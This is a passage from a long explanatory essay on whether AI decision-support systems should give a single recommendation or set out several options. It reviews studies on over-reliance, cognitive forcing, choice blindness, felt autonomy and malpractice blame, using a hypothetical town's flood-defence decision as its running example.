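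People who had to answer first did well on each alien, but treated so few that their total was slightly below that of people without AI. If there is time to treat everyone, the total matters less and the extra 17 seconds may be worthwhile. The scoring also treated every wrong medicine as equally bad, but in a real emergency department one might be fatal.

### Pilots with a few minutes to spare

When an airliner can't land at its planned airport, its pilots have to choose another, often with several minutes to decide. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), explores what kind of AI support would help. (A different Zhang led the image-labelling experiment.) One approach is to recommend an airport. Another is continuous support, which means pointing out relevant facts, such as bad weather at a possible destination, while the pilots are still deciding.

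*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a paper that forms part of the thesis, compared the approaches in a study of 32 professional pilots. Continuous support helped the pilots think about matters the system did not cover, and they decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. So a recommendation can save time even when people have other support. Zhang concludes that the recommendation should come towards the end of the process, after the pilots have formed a picture of the situation.

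That advice suits choosing a diversion airport better than avoiding an imminent collision. Pilots who are diverting may know about a sick passenger or a brake problem that isn't in the system's data, and they have time to take it into account.

### One clearly superior option

People also lose little by getting a single recommendation when one option is best on any reasonable view. The town can check this with its cost estimates. Suppose its hydrologists agree that the probability of a high sea-level rise is between 5% and 15%. The wall would then be expected to cost £43 million to £49 million, compared with about £56 million to £57 million for the wetlands and at least £73 million for relocation. Throughout that range, the wall is more than £8 million cheaper than either alternative.

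"Build the flood wall" is then good advice, unless another plan has an unpriced benefit worth more than £8 million or the town could not afford the £100 million the wall would cost if the sea rose a lot. A system could run this check itself and recommend a plan only if it is best under every plausible assumption. It should still state the condition, but one sentence is enough: "The wall is cheapest unless the chance of a high rise is above one in three."

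Extra options can do harm. In the image-labelling experiment, when the model had labelled a distorted image correctly, people were less accurate with a conformal set (a set of possible labels) than with a single answer. A clearly inferior plan can also act as a decoy, shifting people's choice among the other plans.

A recommendation is most useful when the best option is clear from the data but hard for a person to see. In a study by Layton and colleagues, several pilots who had to sketch their own routes chose ones that led into headwinds, while nearly all of those with computer help avoided headwinds. A correct recommendation adds almost nothing when everyone can already see the best option, and a wrong one can still mislead people, as Gurmankin and colleagues found with volunteers choosing medical treatments.

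### A system much more accurate than its user

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that, on average, a person and an AI system together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments mostly used systems far weaker than today's, so cases where the AI is more accurate have become more common.

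In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, an AI system for diagnosis. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of doctors who decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and it revises its possible diagnoses as results come in. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

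A separate study in *Science* in spring 2026 found a smaller gap, with an OpenAI model reaching a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026).

These studies compared AI with physicians, not with physicians who had AI advice. But the formula from *Beyond AI advice* gives a rough idea of what would happen if physicians made the final decision. Suppose the AI's errors and the physician's errors are independent, and the physician accepts 69% of the AI's correct advice and 31% of its wrong advice when the two disagree:

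| | AI alone | Physician alone | Only the physician right | Only the AI right | Physician with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 6% | 53% | 71% |
| Microsoft's emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 9% | 42% | 73% |
| OpenAI study | 67% | 55% | 18% | 30% | 70% |

In the OpenAI study, a physician with this level of judgement would raise accuracy from 67% to 70%. On the very hard cases, the same judgement would lower it from 83% to 71%. The physician can correct the AI in at most six cases out of 100, but could reject a correct diagnosis in 53. Even a physician who corrected all six mistakes would lower overall accuracy by rejecting more than six of the 53 correct diagnoses.

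A list of diagnoses has the same problem. If it contained the right one 95% of the time, the physician would have to pick correctly from it 87% of the time to match the AI's first answer. As AI gets more accurate, people have fewer of its mistakes to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. This makes it harder to justify offering several options, or letting a person choose at all, on accuracy alone.

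Some of these figures may not carry over to hospitals. The cases the AI gets wrong may also be the hardest for physicians, who would then correct even fewer of its mistakes than the table suggests. But the Microsoft study used simulated cases, and a physician at the bedside may notice something the system has no way to obtain. The study also compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and did not measure whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

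### What a correct diagnosis leaves open

An accurate diagnosis does not always determine the treatment. Suppose everyone agrees that a man has slow-growing prostate cancer. Surgery would reduce his chance of dying of the cancer from 3% to 2%, but would give him a 20% chance of lasting incontinence. If these are the only effects that matter to him, surgery is worthwhile only if he considers incontinence less than a twentieth as bad as dying of the cancer. An AI system could estimate all three percentages correctly and still have no information about how he weighs the two outcomes.

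AI may well be good at treatment decisions too. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model excelled at decisions about managing patients' care. Many of these decisions have an answer that nearly any patient would accept, such as giving antibiotics for a dangerous bacterial infection. Others are harder because well-informed patients would choose differently. One surgeon in the trauma-care experiment objected to the AI's recommendations because "many of these decisions are based on values and not data".

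A hospital could therefore use a single recommendation for the diagnosis and an option appraisal for the treatment. Similarly, the town could accept a very accurate system's conclusion about why the levee is damp, but ask for an option appraisal before deciding whether to move people out of the old quarter.

### Large numbers of routine decisions

Miller accepts recommendations for organisations that make large numbers of decisions, where the time saved adds up. In Benk and Miller's word puzzle, people took about 20 seconds longer with evidence only than with a recommendation. At that rate, an agency that checked 100,000 photographs of levees a year would need about 550 extra hours to use evidence instead, roughly a third of one full-time job. That time would be well spent if the evidence stopped even one levee from failing, so a large number of decisions doesn't by itself justify using recommendations.

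A better reason is that the agency can check thousands of recommendations against what engineers later found. It can learn how often the system is wrong, and for which kinds of levee, then use its recommendations only where its record is good. The council can't do this for a flood defence it chooses once in 40 years.

But people may also stop checking. In Zhang's experiments, members of the public were especially prone to over-reliance after using the AI repeatedly and when decisions were difficult. Showing them which features had influenced the AI reduced over-reliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. An inspector who approves recommendations all day may therefore be a weak safeguard, especially in hard cases, where one is most needed. The agency might learn more by having inspectors examine a small random sample thoroughly, without seeing the recommendation first.

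The same error can also recur across thousands of decisions, as it would with a biased hiring system.

### Recommending only when the system is confident

A system could give one answer when it is confident and show alternatives when it isn't. Conformal sets already work similarly, shrinking to a single label in clear cases. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting reoffending in which people did better when they saw the AI's recommendations only in cases where it was more likely than they were to be right.

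In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) calculated how well another version might work. They gave 100 students visual puzzles with one picture missing from a pattern. One group of 20 saw the AI's answer along with its probability for every possible answer. This group was right 60.5% of the time, while the AI was right on six of the ten puzzles.

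The researchers then calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had replaced the student's whenever the AI's top probability was well ahead of the next one. All of the gain would have come from preventing students from rejecting correct AI answers. Their chance of avoiding a wrong one would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%.

This was a calculation from answers people had already given, so nobody used the mixed system. The rule also removes the person's choice in confident cases, and people who could still decline the advice would probably gain less.

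A second experiment shows how the approach could fail. Eighty students answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, again with an AI that was right on six out of ten questions. The AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. A system that recommended one answer whenever the AI gave that answer a high probability would have hidden the alternatives in many of the cases where students needed them.

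The effect of adding an explanation also differed between the two tasks. On the visual puzzles, every group with AI did much better than students without it, but adding explanations or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. On the logic questions, students were right 72.5% of the time when the AI's answer came with a written explanation, compared with 48.5% for the answer alone and 47.0% for the answer with probabilities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to check when the question is also written. But they used different AI models for the two tasks, which may also explain the difference.

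Occasional advice may also influence people more than constant advice. When Swaroop and colleagues varied the type of support at random from one alien to the next, people without time pressure copied more of the AI's mistakes than those who saw its advice every time. They call this a "scarcity effect". The effect might be useful if the system gives advice only when it is likely to be right, but it would make any mistakes the system makes when confident more damaging.

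### Asking for the person's own answer first

Cognitive forcing is any design that makes people think before they can rely on advice, usually by asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance.

Confidence in a first answer can make people reject good advice, because it leads them to keep wrong answers as well as right ones. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, well below the 76% that the researchers had told them to expect from the AI. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching by about 42%.

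Time pressure can make this worse, perhaps because people in a hurry stay with whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice were more likely to accept that advice when they had longer to decide. In another experiment, people who saw the AI's prediction at the start were more likely to move away from a wrong one when they had longer.

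Users also tend to dislike the extra work. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* notes that people rated systems with cognitive forcing as less useful than other AI systems, and that ophthalmologists disliked having to justify certain decisions because it added steps. If a hospital makes clinicians enter their own answer before they see the recommendation, they could type anything just to get past that step.

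A system could limit this drawback by showing advice immediately to people who use it carefully and asking only the others to answer first. Swaroop and colleagues found that those who copied the AI's mistakes most often in the first half of the experiment tended to do so in the second half too. The researchers suggested this approach after looking at their results and have not tested it, and a clinician who learned that the system had classed them as careless might resent it.

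## Can people give better reasons for a decision when they have seen alternatives?

If the flood wall fails, someone will ask the town's engineer why the council built it. The engineer could repeat the AI's explanation, describe what settled the matter at the time, or make the best case they can for the wall. People call all three of these an explanation, but they can be quite different:

- **The system's account of its output** is what the screen showed, such as "the wall protects the most homes soonest".
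- **The person's actual reasons** are whatever moved them at the time. Perhaps the system's last four recommendations had been good and the meeting was running late.
- **The justification** is the case a person makes afterwards to someone who can hold them to account, such as a court, a patient or a manager. "The wall offered residents the best value" could be a sound justification even if nobody thought of it on the day.

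Showing alternatives might improve the engineer's actual reasons by prompting a real comparison. It might also just supply better material for a justification. (Some laws require organisations to explain certain decisions.)

### Why this rather than that?

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Gajos and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who ask "why this?" often mean "why this rather than that?" A contrastive explanation compares the choice someone made (the fact) with a plausible alternative (the foil). Most AI systems instead give "unilateral" explanations, which only justify the recommendation.

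The right answer to someone who questions a decision depends on which alternative they have in mind. Suppose p, the probability of a high sea-level rise, is 0.4. The wall's expected cost is then £64 million, compared with nearly £70 million for relocation and £61 million for the wetlands. A council that chose the wall can justify it on cost to a resident who wanted relocation, but not to one who wanted the wetlands. An engineer who has seen only the case for the wall would have to give both residents the same answer.

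The main argument that alternatives help people explain a decision is that they provide a contrast, but a single recommendation can also include one, such as "the wall rather than the wetlands, because a high rise is unlikely". Gajos and colleagues favour explanations that anticipate the mistake a person is likely to make. One well-chosen alternative may be more useful than three options that nobody was considering. A list can also contain alternatives that are too easy to reject. A president who picked Kissinger's Option Two could truthfully record that he had rejected two alternatives, even though neither was a serious option.

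### Two records of the same decision

Suppose the council chooses the wall when its hydrologists put p at 0.3. The minutes might read:

> The council approved the flood wall. It followed the recommendation of the decision support system, which the town engineer had reviewed.

Or they might read:

> The council approved the flood wall, at an expected cost of £58 million. It rejected the wetlands (£59.5 million) and relocation (£71.1 million). The wall is cheaper than the wetlands only if the chance of a high sea-level rise is below one in three. The council relied on the hydrologists' estimate of 30%, and will reconsider if that estimate rises before building starts.

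A reviewer with the longer record can repeat the arithmetic, ask where the 30% came from, and see that the wall's advantage was only £1.5 million and that nobody put a price on the old quarter. If new measurements raise the estimate to 40%, they know to reconsider the decision. The shorter record lets them check only that the system recommended the wall and that the engineer reviewed it.

"Followed the recommendation" can be an adequate reason for a decision. For routine levee inspections, an agency could supplement that reason with the system's error rate on similar levees, and together they might justify a decision better than an inspector's own remarks would.

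The longer record has a weakness too, because the engineer could have accepted the recommendation immediately and copied the figures from an appraisal afterwards. A reviewer can use the record to check the comparison, but can't tell from it whether anyone made the comparison before deciding.

### Answering for the process or the result

People can be held accountable for the results of their decisions (outcome accountability) or for how they made them (process accountability). A flood defence is hard to judge by its results, because they take decades to appear and depend partly on luck. Even if the 30% estimate is right and the wall was the council's best choice on expected cost, there is a 30% chance that the sea will rise a lot and the wall will cost £100 million, when relocation would have cost £62 million.

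Process accountability does not always improve judgement. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several cues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability on relatively simple tasks, but not on more complex "configural" tasks, in which the meaning of one cue depends on another. The town's decision looks more like a configural task, because the value of the wetlands depends on how far the sea rises and how well the marsh plants grow.

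Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) review the evidence for process accountability in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, but think this research neglects relationships between the people involved. For example, an engineer who has to document every step might take the requirement as a sign of distrust.

In an earlier review, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) asked whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. People who know their audience's view can tell the audience what it wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* tested this with staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

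An option appraisal wouldn't prevent this, because an engineer who knows that the mayor wants the wall can search the appraisal for figures that favour it. But a single recommendation could make conformity more likely if managers expect staff to follow the system, because staff can then tell from the recommendation what their managers want. Requiring reasons only when staff override the system would add to the pressure, since they could avoid giving reasons by agreeing. The council could instead require reasons either way, and ask for the engineer's comparison before the mayor announces a preference.

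### Does having to write reasons help?

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this on students in a data science course at a US university. Each student drafted a short proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four deliberately flawed, including one that cited an invented or misapplied theory. In the main comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

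Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% for the others, but this difference was not significant. Overall, about 72% of their decisions were correct, compared with 58% for the others.

The students' reasons were often poor. Many who accepted a flawed suggestion wrote little more than "worth adding", and some repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion. Only 14 of those who rejected the suggestion with the false theory questioned whether the theory was true. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant. They made the right decision, but the same reasoning might have led them to accept a false theory that supported their argument.

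Having to give a reason can therefore improve a decision even when the reason wouldn't satisfy a reviewer. But Tao and colleagues could not separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending more time on the decision, and being asked for reasons may have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad. Students also judged each suggestion by itself, so the experiment does not show whether seeing alternatives would have improved their reasons.

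### An AI that comments on people's own reasons

Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared an AI that recommended investments with one that built on people's own reasoning. The 21 participants managed a portfolio for an imaginary cautious investor, choosing from 31 exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares that trade like a single share). Eighteen participants had invested in such funds before. Each participant completed three rounds, the first without AI and the other two with each AI in random order.

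One AI recommended which funds to add or drop. The other asked participants to write down their plan and their reasons, then inserted comments about risks and gaps into their text. The researchers told it not to recommend specific funds, but it sometimes mentioned some as possibilities.

| | AI that commented on reasons | AI that recommended funds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
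| Mental effort score | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Average increase in countries covered | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Participants who gained new insights | 52% | 67% |
| Participants who found it helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Confident in their decisions | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 67% | 43% |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that the comments led to slightly better decisions, mainly because participants spread their money more evenly across countries. The evidence is weak because the team reported no significance tests, and the increase in countries varied so much from person to person that a difference of 0.7 could easily be chance. Participants also spread their money across industries slightly better with the recommendations. With the recommendations, participants went from high confidence to low satisfaction, which the team suggests could be a sign of over-reliance, but satisfaction also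 depended on price changes that the researchers had invented.

Eleven participants preferred the recommendations and ten preferred the comments. Some found writing out their reasons "just annoying", and one "had a hard time describing why I'm doing things". Others thought it was worth the effort because it made them think. The recommendations introduced funds they hadn't considered, while the comments were better at exposing gaps in their plans.

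The comments helped most when people were still making up their minds. Those who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to keep it, and one admitted "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". Writing out reasons first may therefore lead people to hold on to a bad plan, as giving an answer first does.

The recommending AI suggested several funds at once, so the study did not test one option against several. The researchers also did not grade the written reasons, and they did not ask for any when participants used the recommending AI.

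### Defending a choice one did not make

Even a detailed reason may not be the one that led to the decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one of their experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason.

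Later researchers tested this by secretly swapping people's choices. In a 2005 experiment, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) report in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that people noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

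In a further experiment, Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones. They found very few differences in hesitation, certainty, detail or emotion. In longer explanations, people used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives when describing a face they had really chosen, but neither difference appeared in the data from 2005. A reviewer reading only the explanations would have had little chance of telling which described real choices.

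People can also defend moral views they rejected moments earlier. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each person's answers. Most people (69%) missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original position.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on 50 people who were choosing the better of two AI-written answers. Each person explained four choices that Wu had swapped, and they failed to point out 91% of the swaps. But this doesn't mean that they invented reasons 91% of the time. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% drew on the answer the person had really chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. (AI models classified the explanations, with some manual checking.)

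People may also notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped eight choices for each of 41 people who were comparing colour photographs. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Once they knew about the swaps, they correctly identified 83% of the ones they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened more at unreported swaps than at photographs they had chosen, which suggests that they had noticed. But a separate group shown black-and-white faces later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported.

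These results cast doubt on the idea that people are blind to their own choices, but they are not reassuring about the reasons people give for them. Ten people in the colour photograph experiment reported no swaps at the time. Eight of them later said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped photographs, and nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Some people evidently give a reason when asked, even when they know they chose something else.

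People may be especially reluctant to object when the source seems reliable. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. By the same logic, an engineer might be slow to question a trusted AI system's record, even if the reasons in it were not the engineer's own.

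Choosing between two faces in a few seconds is very different from choosing a flood defence over several months. Councillors would notice if the minutes recorded the wrong plan, but they could more easily come to believe they had weighed relocation carefully when they had barely discussed it. An AI-written rationale could make this mistake more likely by giving them convincing sentences to repeat. Notes made before the decision are therefore better evidence of deliberation than a polished account written afterwards.

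### The missing comparison

No experiment appears to have directly compared how well people justify a decision after seeing a single recommendation with how well they do so after seeing alternatives. Trials of patient decision aids come fairly close, but they measured what patients knew and whether their choices matched their values, not how well they could explain those choices to someone else.

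In a fair test, both groups would get the same facts, and independent experts would grade each person's reasons without knowing which format that person had used. The experts would check whether people could name the best option they rejected and the assumption that led them to reject it, and would give no credit for fluency.

The researchers could then change that assumption. An engineer who says they chose the wall because a high sea-level rise is unlikely should switch to the wetlands when its probability, p, increases from 0.3 to 0.4 and nothing else changes. If they keep the wall and offer a new reason, the original reason probably wasn't why they chose it.

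## Who feels responsible, and who is blamed, when a decision goes wrong?

An engineer who chose a flood wall after comparing three plans may feel that the decision was theirs, while one who approved the AI's only recommendation may not. But if the wall fails, residents will decide whom to blame without knowing how the engineer felt. Researchers have tested how the number of options affects people's sense of control, but they have mostly studied blame in cases where the AI gave a single answer.

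### One available action or six

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, studied 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of the drone. Near the end of each video, something went wrong, such as a low battery or a strong wind, and the person had seven seconds to choose an action, such as flying higher or landing immediately. The screen always listed six actions. Depending on the group, the AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one.

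People with one available action saved more drones and decided faster than every other group. They also felt less autonomous than every other group, and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. The differences generally grew as the experiment went on. These are the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, according to the researchers' statistical model:

| Available actions | Autonomy after first video | Autonomy after ninth | Meaningfulness after first video | Meaningfulness after ninth |
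|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.17 | 4.96 | 4.72 |
| Two | 4.62 | 4.81 | 5.08 | 5.18 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.27 | 5.43 |

The gain in accuracy depended on a perfect AI. In the first nine videos, the one action that would save the drone was always available, so people with a single available action could fail only by running out of time. Because the experiment restricted people's choices instead of advising them, this group also couldn't reject the AI's choice and pick another action. People who receive a recommendation normally can, and they might feel more autonomous than this group did.

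People felt about as much autonomy with two available actions as with six. Faas and colleagues see this as an ethical problem because a designer could make people feel in charge by offering "pseudo-choices" that make little practical difference. Kissinger's Option Two was such a choice.

In the tenth video, no action could prevent a crash. The researchers then asked people how responsible they felt and how much they and the system were to blame, but did not report the answers. The reported results are therefore about autonomy, which is related to felt responsibility but is not the same thing.

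*Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (Barlas and Obhi, 2013) came closer to measuring whether people feel that they caused something. People pressed a button, heard a tone, and reported when the press or the tone had happened. When people act voluntarily, the action and its result tend to seem closer together in time, and psychologists use the size of this effect as a sign of how strongly people feel they are the cause. The effect was strongest when people had seven actions to choose from, weaker with three, and weakest with one. But pressing a button is very different from choosing a flood defence, and people may not be aware of a feeling that is detected only through their sense of timing.

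### When every option is bad

Having a choice can also make people feel worse. *Tragic Choices* (Botti, Orfali and Iyengar, 2009) analysed interviews with 19 parents or couples whose newborn babies had died after a decision to limit life support. The parents had made the decision in the nine American cases, and the doctors had made it in the ten French cases. American parents often described guilt, and one said, "I felt I played a part in an execution." None of the French parents expressed guilt. However, choice may not be the only reason for this difference, because the American parents had also dealt with medical teams that changed more often, and the two cultures differ in other ways.

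To separate the choice from these other differences, the researchers asked students to imagine being the parent of a baby in this situation. One group chose between continuing and ending treatment. A second group learned about both options, but the doctors decided to end treatment. A third group learned only that the doctors had decided to end treatment. The researchers compared everyone for whom treatment ended, using a scale of distress from 1 to 9:

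| | Average distress |
|---|---|
| Chose to end treatment | 7.35 |
| Doctors chose, parents knew both options | 6.61 |
| Doctors chose, parents did not hear about continuing | 7.53 |

Leaving the choice to doctors reduced distress only when people knew what the alternative was. A system that hides the alternatives to spare people a painful comparison might therefore not reduce their distress. However, the study did not include a group that had to approve a single recommendation without seeing the alternative, as a council does when it sees only "Move the households".

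The people who chose felt worse even though they were more confident that the decision was the best one. They strongly disliked having to choose but were reluctant to let the doctors decide. Botti and colleagues argue that feeling like the cause of an outcome makes good outcomes feel better and bad ones feel worse. This would explain why participants welcomed autonomy in the drone experiment, where a good choice saved the drone, but found it a burden here, where every outcome was terrible.

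In a further experiment, all the students who had to choose read about both options, but some also read that the doctors thought there was nothing to do but end treatment. Among people who chose to end treatment, average distress was 7.42 without this opinion and 6.81 with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p is about 0.1, roughly calculated from the averages and spreads). But people who chose were significantly more distressed than people whose doctors chose only if they had not read the opinion. The opinion did not significantly change how many people chose to end treatment.

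This is the closest available evidence on how people feel when they see several options with and without a recommendation. It suggests that adding a recommendation can relieve some of the burden of choosing. That relief is clearly good for parents who have made a medically sound decision, but less clearly so when councillors are about to move families out of the old quarter, because councillors who feel little guilt may not look very hard for an alternative.

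### What kind of advice do people want?

Most research on advice covers only recommendations to choose a particular option. In *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, Dalal and Bonaccio (2010) compared this kind of advice with recommendations against an option, information about the options, and suggestions about how to decide, as well as with sympathy. People often preferred information about the options.

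*How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) describes two studies in which hundreds of students rated advice about imaginary decisions. In the first, they imagined a friend advising them on which job to apply for. In the second, they imagined asking an expert where to open a shop, how to lay off staff or how to invest an inheritance. Students rated information most highly in both studies, but they also particularly welcomed a recommendation from the expert, especially about the investment.

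People may want more direction when they are ill. The University of Chicago's Booth business school describes research by Emma Levine, Celia Gaertig and Samantha Kassirer in which people facing difficult, uncertain medical decisions wanted a doctor's guidance as well as autonomy. An option appraisal that marks one option as the best would provide both, although the mark is likely to influence the choice.

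None of this shows which kind of advice leads to better decisions, or which kind people would be glad to have had after a bad result. Someone who asks for information when choosing an investment may wish, if it does badly, that an expert had told them what to do.

### How people judge doctors who reject the AI's advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked Americans to judge an imaginary doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk that a jury would find the doctor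 liable.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with members of the American and German public and with German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts often leave the judgement to a jury. Across the two studies, the ratings of 4,164 people were:

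| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 data, following the AI's recommendation protected the doctor more than giving the standard dose did. Whichever dose the doctor gave, people rated the decision 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended that dose. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points. In the 2023 American data, the AI's support added 0.42 points and the standard dose added 0.29. The two studies worded the question slightly differently, so the smaller effects don't prove that attitudes changed.

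A doctor who gets an unusual recommendation can't count on avoiding blame by sticking to standard practice. When the AI recommended the high dose, people in all three later samples judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. When it recommended the standard dose, all three groups judged accepting it more reasonable than rejecting it.

The patient was harmed in these experiments, so, as Tobia and colleagues point out, the doctors who rejected the AI's advice had rejected correct advice, while those who accepted it had followed wrong advice. People were more forgiving of a doctor who made the same mistake as the AI than of one who made a mistake the AI would have prevented. The experiments don't show how people judge doctors who override a wrong recommendation and save the patient, but those doctors are rarely sued.

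### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Mock jurors also judge radiologists more harshly when an AI system caught the problem they missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 people. In one of its two imaginary lawsuits, a radiologist failed to spot bleeding in a patient's brain. The share of people who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had done:

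| AI's role | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row was the share of the AI's all-clear results that were wrong. Bernstein thinks people often assume AI is perfect, so they are more sympathetic to radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. This gives hospitals a reason to measure and record how often their systems are wrong.

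Blame also depends on whether the radiologist looks at the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study, published in March 2026, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after the warning. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient in the story then received a drug that worsened the bleeding, which caused permanent injury.

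In both versions, the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion and the patient suffered the same injury. People may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent view, or just for looking twice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no version had the radiologist look twice after seeing the AI's warning.

Blame for wrongly overruling an AI could encourage over-reliance. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because disagreeing and being wrong "will be used against you". Patients may then have unnecessary scans and worry. In a 2026 survey, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. This cause of over-reliance differs from anchoring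 or a narrow search because a radiologist might be fairly sure the AI is wrong and still order the extra scan.

The body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has recently received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor, according to an opinion article by Sokol cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026. Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and that they give a better reason than that the system made it. According to the review, this advice is consistent with research on how people use such systems.

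### Would a list change who gets the blame?

None of these experiments on blame varied the number of options the AI showed. It always either recommended one dose or classified a scan as normal or abnormal. The results suggest that a list of options might have two opposite effects.

A list might protect the doctor from blame. If the screen had shown both doses as reasonable choices, either decision would have had some support from the AI, and that support raised people's ratings in the chemotherapy experiment. But a list could also expose the doctor, because it would prove that they had seen the treatment that would have worked, and a patient's lawyer could ask why they ignored it. Which effect is stronger could depend on whether the list was ranked. A doctor who wrongly picked the third option of a ranked list would probably face harder questions than one who wrongly picked the first.

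Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors the same patient, treatment and injury, and changing only whether the AI recommended that treatment, listed it first or listed it without ranking.

### Responsibility with authority, or blame without power?

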